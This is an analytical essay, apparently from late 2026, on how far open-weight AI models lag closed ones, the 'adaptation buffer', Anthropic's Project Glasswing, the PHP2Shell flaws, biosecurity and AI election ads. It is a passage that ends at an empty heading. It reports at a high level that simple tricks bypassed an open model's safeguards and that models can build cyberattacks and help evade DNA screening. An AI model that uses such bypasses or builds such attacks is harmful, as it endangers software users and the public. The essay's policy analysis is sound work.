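Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a general index. Epoch AI uses its own index, while CAISI, a US government testing centre, runs its own evaluations. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report results only on cybersecurity. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) also covers only cybersecurity, and updates the institute's July estimate using results from attacks on simulated computer networks.

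| Source | Ability | Period or model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Cyber | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
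| AISI | Cyber | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | About 5 months |

Most of the estimates fall between three and seven months, with no clear trend. AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026, and has since held roughly steady. Epoch AI's average for general ability was three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

A general score can also hide a large gap in a particular skill. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 95 days behind on Raschka's index when it came out, but it scored 32.2% on hacking tests, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The measured lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4–6 months where the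 questions were public and 8–10 months where they were private. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide to what a criminal could do with the model.

Raschka's figure also depends on the date it is measured. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 64 days after a closed model reached the same score. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, but only because nobody had released a better open model in the meantime. The 64 days matter more for defenders, because that is how long the ability was available in public products before anyone could download a model that had it. Companies may have had the ability privately for longer, but that extra time helps defenders only if the companies warn them.

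A case from 2026 illustrates the lag between a restricted AI model and an openly available one with similar abilities. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had similarly strong abilities. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64–100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and Mantell and Stewart scored GLM-5.3 slightly below Mythos Preview, at 160 against 165. But the models were close enough that the period of exclusive access was ending.

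### Learning from a rival's answers

One disputed reason for the short lag is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers to many thousands of questions. Lebovic (2026) writes in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that many people, including the White House and Anthropic, have accused Chinese developers of distilling American models.

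Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. People disagree about how much ability it transfers. A White House memorandum from April 2026 said that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but can look comparable on selected tests. Lebovic replies that this was true a few months earlier but is no longer always true, citing GLM-5.1's hacking skills as a counterexample. The longer lag on private benchmarks is consistent with the memorandum's view, but tuning a model to public tests could also produce that lag without any distillation.

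If distillation is the main route, securing the weights won't stop the spread, because distilling a model requires only an ordinary account. Companies would have to verify their customers' identities and watch for suspicious patterns of questions, or withhold their strongest models. Even withholding a model may not delay the spread by much. Few people had access to Mythos Preview, but Z.ai came close to matching it within months, whether through its own research or with help from other strong models that were on sale by then.

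### The adaptation buffer

Toner proposes instead to use whatever delay there is between knowing that a dangerous capability is coming and that capability becoming widely available. She calls this delay an adaptation buffer. AISI calls much the same thing "preparation time".

Preparation for a dangerous AI capability can begin before the capability exists. If researchers forecast it six months before the first company achieves it, and open-weight models have it nine months after that, there are 15 months to prepare. Hospitals and power companies that need 24 months to secure their systems would still be nine months short.

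| Month | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Researchers forecast the capability, and the defence programme starts |
| 6 | The first frontier model has it |
| 15 | Anyone can download a model that has it |
| 24 | The defence programme is complete |

The buffer is 15 months, so these organisations are exposed for nine months even if they start on the first day. If Congress takes six months to approve the money, they are exposed for 15 months. If the lag were five months, which is closer to the recent figures for hacking, the buffer would shrink to 11 months.

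Better forecasting can lengthen the buffer before a dangerous capability spreads by starting it earlier, and restriction can lengthen it by delaying its end. Toner praises companies for running trials of how much their models help people with the steps of making a bioweapon. OpenAI warned in 2025 that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner took that as a sign that the buffer for this capability had already begun. In the example, a restriction that doubled the lag from nine months to 18 would give the defenders all the time they need.

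Toner is glad that companies keep new frontier models private while open equivalents lag behind, and she is happy to call that nonproliferation if others want to. But she opposes a permanent regime to keep a fixed capability out of everyone's hands, which she takes Hendrycks and colleagues to be proposing. She finds that many other advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only a year or two of delay. The dispute is therefore about how long restrictions should last and what they are for.

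Even a short delay in the spread of a dangerous capability can be valuable. Suppose a defence programme protects an equal share of systems each month and takes 24 months to finish, and the damage when the capability spreads is proportional to the share still unprotected. If the capability spreads at month 15, 37.5% of systems are unprotected. Three more months would bring this down to 25%, reducing the damage by a third. Restriction can therefore be worthwhile even if, as critics object, it delays the spread by only a few months. But if a government restricts a model and does nothing else, all systems are still unprotected when the capability spreads, and the delay does not reduce the damage.

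Toner acknowledges that the strategy could fail. A new technique might make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without warning. Several threats might also arrive together, along with an economic or geopolitical crisis. If that happened within a few years, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". She also limits the argument to misuse, and is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control. The first real test of the buffer came in 2026, when Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing.

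### The price of extraordinary measures

Kapoor and Narayanan also object to long restrictions because of what they would do to a free society. They list three features of an extraordinary intervention: it restricts people because of a harm that hasn't happened yet, it falls on people who wouldn't cause the harm directly, and it bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification needs to be.

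Voluntary testing before a model's release is a mild intervention on this scale. Kapoor and Narayanan think it could help by giving defenders more time, and they call chip export controls modest. Requiring a licence for every new model, or banning open weights, would be much more serious. The ban Hendrycks and colleagues propose on publishing virologist models has the first two marks but not necessarily the third, since countries would agree to it and legislatures could debate it.

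Kapoor and Narayanan fear that a government trying to hold back AI indefinitely would have to keep adding restrictions as the technology got cheaper, much like the inspectors in Toner's uranium example. They point to encryption, which US officials once argued would help criminals hide. The officials restricted its export, proposed that the government should always have a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid most of these measures. Encryption now protects online banking and shopping, so strict control would have done a lot of damage.

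The encryption case shows that governments can misjudge a technology, but it is a weak guide to the most dangerous capabilities. Encryption mainly protects people, so even the rule that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would have let it spread freely. That rule would not allow the free spread of a model that could guide someone through making a pandemic virus. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that Americans have sometimes accepted new government powers in response to a technology, as they did after terrorists began using dynamite.

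Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If it is the main defence, one discovery that makes models cheaper to train could defeat it, and they argue that the damage will be greater "when the dam eventually breaks". A levee can similarly make a flood more damaging if people build houses behind it because they trust it. The failure of a restriction is worse only if people prepared less because they trusted the restriction. Kapoor and Narayanan don't show that this happens, and a government can restrict a capability and prepare for its spread at the same time.

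Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that they have several layers of defence, which they compare to slices of Swiss cheese, with each slice covering the holes in another. That works when the holes are in different places. But publishing the weights of a dangerous model can get past all three pillars at once. Information security has already failed, users can strip out the safeguards, and the model may run on too few chips for anyone to notice. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore seem right on this point.

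They propose spreading the defences out instead. For biological attacks, that means guarding the steps an attacker takes after getting advice from an AI. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests, and governments can track dangerous materials. These measures also work against attackers who don't use AI.

### Can governments do either?

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience is also hard to put into practice. Congress would have to pass laws and provide money, agencies would have to cooperate, and someone would have to get help to thousands of schools, hospitals and small utilities. They doubt that the US government is good at this, after decades of adding procedures and points at which someone can block a decision. When they wrote, one of the few signs of federal action on AI and cybersecurity was a letter of recommendations from members of Congress. Restriction is more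 tempting because a president can order it alone and the burden falls on a few rich companies. Kapoor and Narayanan would still prefer to repair ordinary government, because managing every later technology will depend on it too.

That is a reasonable hope for the long run, but it doesn't help much when the buffer is 11 months. If a government can't carry out a 24-month programme, a few months of delay may be the only protection many organisations get, and they would have to use that time to protect themselves.

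Restriction also requires competence, and it requires cooperation from other countries. The best open-weight models are Chinese. On 3 December 2026, the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on Raschka's index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If the United States had banned its own companies from publishing weights, the best open-weight model would still have been 93 days behind, because Chinese companies could have kept publishing theirs. Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for openness. The White House's voluntary framework for testing models reportedly excluded open ones.

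Hendrycks and colleagues think China could be persuaded, because it has as much to fear from terrorists as anyone. They note that the United States helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed, and did so out of self-interest. Chinese developers have already taken some small steps. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai delayed the model's public release by about two weeks for security checks and said it would at first limit the most sensitive hacking functions to trusted users. Constantin's (2026) *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* reports that Moonshot went further and removed hacking data before publishing the model. This may have made Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous, but on three of AISI's simulated networks it still did about as well as Claude Mythos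 5, which Anthropic had released in June.

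## What happened when software defenders got a head start in 2026?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave access only to about 50 organisations whose software many others rely on, such as Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites. Anthropic also used the model to search for flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders repair as much as they could before somebody released a similar model to everyone.

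Glasswing wasn't a controlled test of Toner's adaptation buffer, because nobody can observe what attackers would have done if Anthropic had released the model in April. And most of the figures come from Anthropic, which chose the partners and sells the technology.

### Many flaws, few repairs

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the project's partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one release of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

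In open-source code, checking and fixing flaws went more slowly than finding them. The model had found 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 to be real, but only 1,094 to be as serious as the model had rated them. One real flaw was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. It would have let a criminal run a fake bank website that looked genuine to a visitor's browser. The maintainers of wolfSSL fixed it. Overall, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%.

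Anthropic expected that share to rise. Researchers usually wait 90 days after reporting a flaw to its maintainers before making it public, and most of that time had yet to pass. Anthropic also thought it was undercounting repairs, because maintainers often fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic then has to spot the change itself. But it acknowledged that much of the shortfall was real. Several maintainers had told Anthropic they were overloaded, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

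By November the programme looked much worse, at least in one widely quoted count. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported that Anthropic had marked 217 of 37,966 findings as fixed, or 0.6%. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws and which ones attackers use, so it, like Anthropic, has some commercial interest in the subject.

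Both numbers in that fraction are misleading. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the 37,966 as every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone had checked them. Most had never reached a maintainer, so maintainers had little chance to fix them. The 217 comes from a public ledger of individual findings, while Anthropic's summary page (2026) gives 629 patched flaws for the same day, 2 November. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had already found a gap in September, with 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the summary page, and suspected that nobody had reviewed the ledger carefully.

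Neither figure includes flaws the partners fixed in their own products. Mozilla's 271 fixes alone outnumber the 217. However, Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, even if no one has installed it.

A fairer measure is the share of reported flaws that maintainers have patched. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, gives the figures for May, which cover flaws of every severity.

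| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports patched doubled, but the number still open tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic sent maintainers about 150 reports a week, net of withdrawals, and they patched about 23 a week. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the existing reports, even if no more arrived. The customary 90-day delay no longer explains the backlog, because all the reports made by 22 May were well past it by November. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those early reports, about 60% of them would have remained open.

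Some of the open reports don't need a repair, however. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without an outside check, and warns that these may include false alarms. Anthropic says 94.2% of the findings that outside firms reviewed were real, but this includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Maintainers also rate the findings as less severe than Claude does. Among findings that both had rated by September, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity grades, while maintainers put 51.3% there.

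The case of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, shows how different the maintainers' view can be. In the spring Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, and the maintainers confirmed one, which was of low severity. In October Anthropic started a scanning service for projects that opt in. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers had published 34 reports from the service. They had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and left nine undecided. Although curl is an unusually hard test, because people had already searched it with several other AI tools, handling these reports was a lot of work for six minor flaws.

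### Cheap to find, slow to fix

Anthropic wrote in May that progress in software security used to be limited by the speed of finding flaws, and was now limited by the speed of checking, reporting and patching them. When an AI model flags a possible flaw, somebody has to reproduce it, work out whether an attacker could reach it and check that nobody has already reported it. A maintainer then has to design a fix that doesn't break the programs that depend on the code, and everyone who runs the software has to install the new version. AI has made finding flaws far faster and helps somewhat with the other steps, but people still do much of that work. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average.

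Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and a new model can find them all in a day. The people who maintain the program get the model 20 weeks before attackers do. A company that can repair ten flaws a week finishes with ten weeks to spare. Two volunteers who together repair one a week will still have 80 left when attackers get the model. Doubling either the head start or the volunteers' speed would cut that to 60. The extra speed is more valuable because it keeps helping after the head start ends. Money can also buy speed, whereas the length of the head start depends on what rival developers do.

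Fixing a fifth of the flaws in the volunteers' program may not make it a fifth safer. An attacker who needs only one flaw still has 80 to choose from. But if an attack requires several flaws at once, a few repairs could stop it.

In Anthropic's figures, companies patched flaws faster than volunteers did. Within three weeks of the launch of Claude Security, a tool for business customers, people had used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is about 700 a week, compared with 23 a week in the open-source programme. The comparison is rough, because the 2,100 probably included many small flaws and the tool had many customers. But Anthropic's explanation for the gap is persuasive. A business can tell an employee to fix a flaw in its own code. An open-source project often has to wait for an unpaid volunteer, who hears about the flaw from a stranger and may already have many worthless AI-written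 reports to read.

Commercial products contain a great deal of open-source code, so companies can't leave the volunteers to catch up alone. A bank with excellent programmers is still exposed if its website uses a library with an unrepaired flaw. Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in August, four months after it started producing the reports (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

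### The end of the head start

By then the head start was almost over. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Z.ai released the weights at the end of the month, after a two-week delay for security checks and about 20 weeks after Glasswing began. Anthropic had described the programme as a head start on models like this, and Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that such models "have now arrived".

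During those 20 weeks Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, but most of the world's defenders were still outside the programme. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that one of them, the model-sharing site Hugging Face, turned to Z.ai's previous open-weight model, GLM-5.2, after an attack on its infrastructure. It couldn't use Anthropic's newest models because of government restrictions on AI for cybersecurity.

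Once attackers have a capable model too, publishing a fix creates a new danger for people who haven't installed it yet. In the Firefox study by Ament and colleagues, GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six versions of the browser released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000, but preparation and testing brought the researchers' total spending to over $100,000. They spent a similar sum on Chrome without a successful attack, but warn that a better model or more effort might produce one.

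Firefox was one of Glasswing's great successes, but its users were still vulnerable in the days before a repair reached them. Both browsers now ship updates every week, which may not be fast enough, since the attacks took less than two days to build. Fixes for most other software reach users much more slowly. Silcock (2026), in *Is this the new cyber normal?*, suggests that system administrators should assume attackers may have a working method as soon as anyone announces a security fix.

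### The October disclosures

In late October, so many serious software flaws became public within a few days that people online began calling the month "Black October". The two most alarming, which became known as PHP2Shell, were in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. Under certain conditions, they let a stranger run commands on somebody else's server.

Defenders found the remote code execution (RCE) flaws in PHP. Barnes (2026) recounts in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* that the PHP Foundation had joined an OpenAI programme similar to Glasswing, and that the security firm Calif was auditing PHP as part of it. Another firm, Wiz, found the same flaws. Silcock reports that both teams used leading closed models, from OpenAI and Google. The episode therefore shows what defenders can find with early access, and is not evidence that open-weight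 models had let criminals find the flaws first.

Auditors had already noticed one of the two flaws in 2024, but PHP's developers couldn't agree on a fix, and nobody could work out how an attacker would use it. Setting it aside was understandable, because the developers had many more urgent problems. But AI has become much better at turning a theoretical weakness into a real attack, so other flaws that developers once dismissed as harmless may need another look. Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, reports that the PHP Foundation now wants the companies that depend on PHP to pay for its security work.

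The repair then went badly. News of the flaws leaked, and on 20 October PHP's developers had to announce a fix before they could release it. They brought the release forward by a day, to 21 October. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an attempt to use the flaws four days before the release. That was three days before the announcement, so at least one attacker had either learned of the flaws from an earlier leak or found them independently. System administrators spent release day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had worked.

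Many organisations took their websites offline until they could install the fix. Eadicicco and Ziady (2026), in *Websites shut down globally after AI finds flaw*, describe governments and companies around the world racing to make repairs. The shutdowns were costly, but Popular AI's *PHP2Shell* (2026) points out that they were precautions, and that a site that went offline hadn't necessarily been hacked.

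Some attacks succeeded. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that attackers linked to China compromised 24 firewalls and broke into a network connected to the US government. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that other attackers accessed password data and the secrets behind two-step logins at a European government body, and describes signs that they used AI agents. These breaches are serious, but there were far fewer than the number of vulnerable websites might suggest. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, judged at the end of October that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks.

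Most of the other October news was about flaws that had been found, with much less evidence that they had harmed anyone. *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a flaw in GitLab, a system programmers use to store and manage code, that affected versions going back 12 years. A third critical flaw in PHP became public two days after the fix for the first two. Its fix was still on the way on 19 November, nearly four weeks later, according to *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026).

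The number of disclosed flaws depends partly on how hard people are looking, so it can rise while software gets safer. VulnCheck has traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic and knows of attackers using only two of them, which it takes as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number used would be about as low if Glasswing had achieved its purpose, which was to have defenders repair flaws before attackers discovered them.

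### Would an open release in April have been a disaster?

A few weeks before the October disclosures, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open-weight models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had become open-weight in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3, a model of similar ability, had been available for over a month and little seemed to have changed. He thought an open release in April would have led to more attacks, but by speeding up existing trends rather than causing a sudden break.

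Lambert returned to the question on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He largely stands by his argument but is now "nervous about it". He admits that he should have said what he meant by "fine", and that the word understates what is coming for anyone who wasn't expecting a difficult period. The software industry will have to change how it works, at considerable expense. He still thinks the more dramatic warnings went too far, such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin's remark in April that the model would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states.

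Lambert is right that a software flaw does not necessarily lead to harm. The Firefox attack, for example, works only on someone who visits a website that the attacker controls. He also carefully considers evidence against his view. Shortly before he published, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance suspended withdrawals because it suspected that hackers had stolen billions. He notes that such firms were suffering huge thefts long before AI could help, so the case is weak evidence of what AI has changed.

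But the quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release can't show what would have happened if Anthropic had published Mythos Preview in April. By late August, Mozilla and the other partners had spent 20 weeks repairing their software with the help of a model of similar strength, whereas in April attackers could have used Mythos Preview on the unrepaired versions. The quiet is equally consistent with Lambert's view that the danger was never so great and with Glasswing having removed much of it. Two months is also a short time to judge by, because victims may take longer than that to discover a break-in.

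### What the 20 weeks bought

The clearest benefit went to large organisations that could repair their own products. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. Some of the increase probably came from money and attention rather than Mythos. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use, OpenAI had its own defence programme, and older models were already good at finding flaws. The 2,100 repairs made with Claude Security support this explanation, since those customers were using Claude Opus 4.7, which was on general sale.

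Mythos Preview stood out more for building attacks than for finding flaws. Epoch AI estimated that its ability to build attacks was about seven months ahead of the trend, with an uncertainty range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already available to the public, was only two or three months ahead. So keeping Mythos Preview private probably did more to slow attackers down than to help defenders find flaws, many of which they could have found with commercially available models. The two effects still worked together, because repairs made with any model were more useful while attackers lacked the best tool for exploiting unrepaired software.

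The 20-week head start was much too short for open-source software. By early September, days after GLM-5.3's weights came out, maintainers had patched 421 flaws, while thousands of confirmed and suspected ones remained. A longer head start would have helped, but Anthropic couldn't extend it alone, because Z.ai's release ended it. Anthropic could have arranged more help for maintainers before the reports began to arrive. It knew in April that its model could find thousands of flaws, and it could have foreseen that maintainers would have to fix them.

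Withholding the model still looks like the right decision. Legitimate users lost some months of access, including some defenders who needed it, but the makers of some of the world's most important software gained time to repair hundreds of flaws. The circumstances were unusually favourable, however. Software makers can send the same repair to millions of computers at almost no cost, and they already knew how to make one when the head start began. A hospital that needs two years to replace its systems would have gained very little from a 20-week head start.

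### Proving that code is safe

Defenders who find flaws one at a time have to keep racing attackers to the next one, because a better model may find flaws that the last one missed. A more lasting defence is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program can't fail in a particular way. The proof covers every possible input, which ordinary testing can't do. A function that takes a single 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, so a million tests would cover only about one in every 18 trillion.

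Programmers have known for decades how to verify software with mathematical proofs, but the process has been too slow for most programs. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI could make verification take much less work by writing the proofs.

This would also avoid part of the bottleneck that slowed Glasswing. A person has to check whether each flaw an AI reports is real, but a computer can check every step of a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. A proof also stays valid when attackers get better models. One of the PHP flaws was a memory error that people saw in 2024, but they couldn't tell whether it was dangerous. A proof covering that part of the code would have ruled it out.

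People still have to decide what to prove, and a program free of memory errors can still give a stranger the wrong permissions. A proof may also cover only inputs up to a certain size, or only programs that do one thing at a time. When programmers change the code, they need a new proof. PHP is far bigger than most libraries, and nobody has come close to verifying all of it. Even if someone did, a website would be safe only after its administrator installed the verified version, and that step took many websites offline in October.

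## What is being done to prepare society for AI, and is it enough?

Preparing for epidemics, election campaigns and lost jobs takes longer than repairing software, where a company can send the same fix to millions of computers overnight. It requires buying equipment, passing laws and helping people one at a time. Governments and AI companies began to put substantial money into this work in 2026.

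### Biological attacks

In biology, the fear is that AI will guide someone with little training through making a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. From June to August 2025, 153 people with almost no lab experience attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus used was harmless. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual filters for dangerous questions.

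Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%), though that difference could be due to chance. They also tended to get further through each task before failing. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because keeping cells alive depends on technique that is easier to copy from a video than from written instructions.

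Because so few people finished, the trial rules out less than it seems to. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

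In the trial, high scores on written biology tests did not translate into much practical help for beginners, so a new model's danger can't be judged from its test scores alone. But every model in the trial is now out of date, and the result can't show that today's models are equally unhelpful. The 2025 models often gave wrong DNA sequences for one of the core tasks, a kind of mistake that better models stop making, whereas beginners' poor manual skills may remain a problem for longer. The trial also leaves out trained biologists, who can tell a good answer from a bad one, and the work of obtaining materials, which the organisers supplied. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case. More evidence should come from a project described in UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*, which will examine how test scores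 relate to real laboratory ability.

The first line of defence is to control access to materials. Most laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This form of adaptation works only if nearly every supplier does it well. In a test that MIT researchers described in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. The following year, Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After the software makers patched their programs, the programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

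Many large suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders voluntarily, but a determined buyer can look for one that doesn't. A 2024 US rule would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump told officials to replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.

Since some orders will get through, the next task is to notice an outbreak early. In 2022 British health officials found poliovirus in London's sewage and offered children boosters before any case of paralysis appeared. They knew what to look for, but an engineered virus might not match any known sequence. Officials would then have to sequence everything in a sample and watch for anything spreading unusually fast, which is harder and more expensive.

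Masks and clean air help against any airborne germ, including one that nobody has identified. In a randomised trial in 600 Bangladeshi villages, published in 2022, promoting masks raised proper mask-wearing from 13% to 42% and reduced symptomatic COVID-19 by about 9%. Most people in those villages still did not wear masks properly, so the trial provides little evidence of how well a good respirator protects someone who always wears it.

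Filters and ultraviolet lamps have the advantage that nobody needs to remember to use them. In a room-sized test chamber, one type of lamp removed about 98% of live airborne bacteria within minutes. Results in ordinary buildings are weaker. A trial of ultraviolet lamps in Australian homes for older people, published in 2025, found no significant drop in respiratory infections on its main measure, although a secondary analysis suggested a fall of about 12%. Air cleaning can't do much about a virus that passes between two people sitting close together.

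Broad-spectrum medicines, which would work against many different viruses, are the least certain of these measures. The best example from COVID-19 is dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. It calms the patient's immune system rather than attacking the virus. Drugs that attack viruses can fail even against close relatives of the virus they were intended for. Governments had stockpiled tecovirimat against smallpox, but in trials against mpox it didn't heal patients' sores any faster.

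Britain has announced one of the largest new programmes. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists £165 million for biosecurity, of which £100 million is for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for surveillance and for medicines against priority pathogens. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab will start with early detection and faster development of vaccines and treatments. But Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, notes that the government named no director, site or start date. Leaving protective equipment and air cleaning out of the lab's first tasks seems a mistake, because people could use both from the first day of an outbreak, while even a fast vaccine would take months.

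### Fake media in the 2026 midterms

AI can harm elections by making voters believe in events that never happened or doubt real ones. The US midterms of November 2026 were the first in which campaigns used AI-generated ads on a large scale. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting them, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). That implies they spent only about $60,000 in 2024, which is the main reason the multiple is so large. About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. Ad spending of all kinds had passed $7 billion by late October 2026, according to *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026), so AI-generated ads accounted for less than 3% of the total.

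The main adaptive measure is a label telling viewers that an ad contains AI-generated material. More than 70% of AI campaign videos had no such label (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). Wesleyan researchers had by then found 220 of these ads (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*), so over 150 went unlabelled. The unlabelled ads were not necessarily deceptive, since some campaigns used AI as a substitute for stock footage, but another ad showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a monologue that the candidate never gave.

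Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame the missing labels on a patchwork of state laws. More than half the states have passed laws on political deepfakes, but courts have struck down some of California's. Campaigns also have little reason to label their ads voluntarily. In a 2024 experiment at New York University, a label on a political ad mainly lowered people's opinion of the candidate who ran it.

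Better compliance might not have helped much, because labels have only weak effects on what people believe. In a 2025 study, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. Of those told that an AI was the author, 92% believed it, but the arguments changed their views as much as they changed other participants' views. In experiments by Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues, labels on news-style posts did lower belief, but for true posts as well as false ones.

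Public warnings have similar problems. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a fake video of someone confessing to wrongdoing and warned them that it was fake. Many still let the confession influence their judgement, including some who believed the warning. John Ternovski and colleagues found that general warnings that deepfakes exist made people disbelieve real political videos without making them better at spotting fake ones.

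None of these experiments measured the effect of labels in the midterms, and the spending figures don't show whether AI ads changed any votes. Political ads usually change very few. When Alexander Coppock and colleagues tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people, the average ad shifted voting intentions by less than one percentage point. AI makes ads cheaper to produce, but doesn't obviously make them more persuasive. A convincing fake released the night before an election is a greater worry, because nobody would have time to answer it. A label wouldn't help there either, since whoever made the fake would leave it off.

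### Lost jobs

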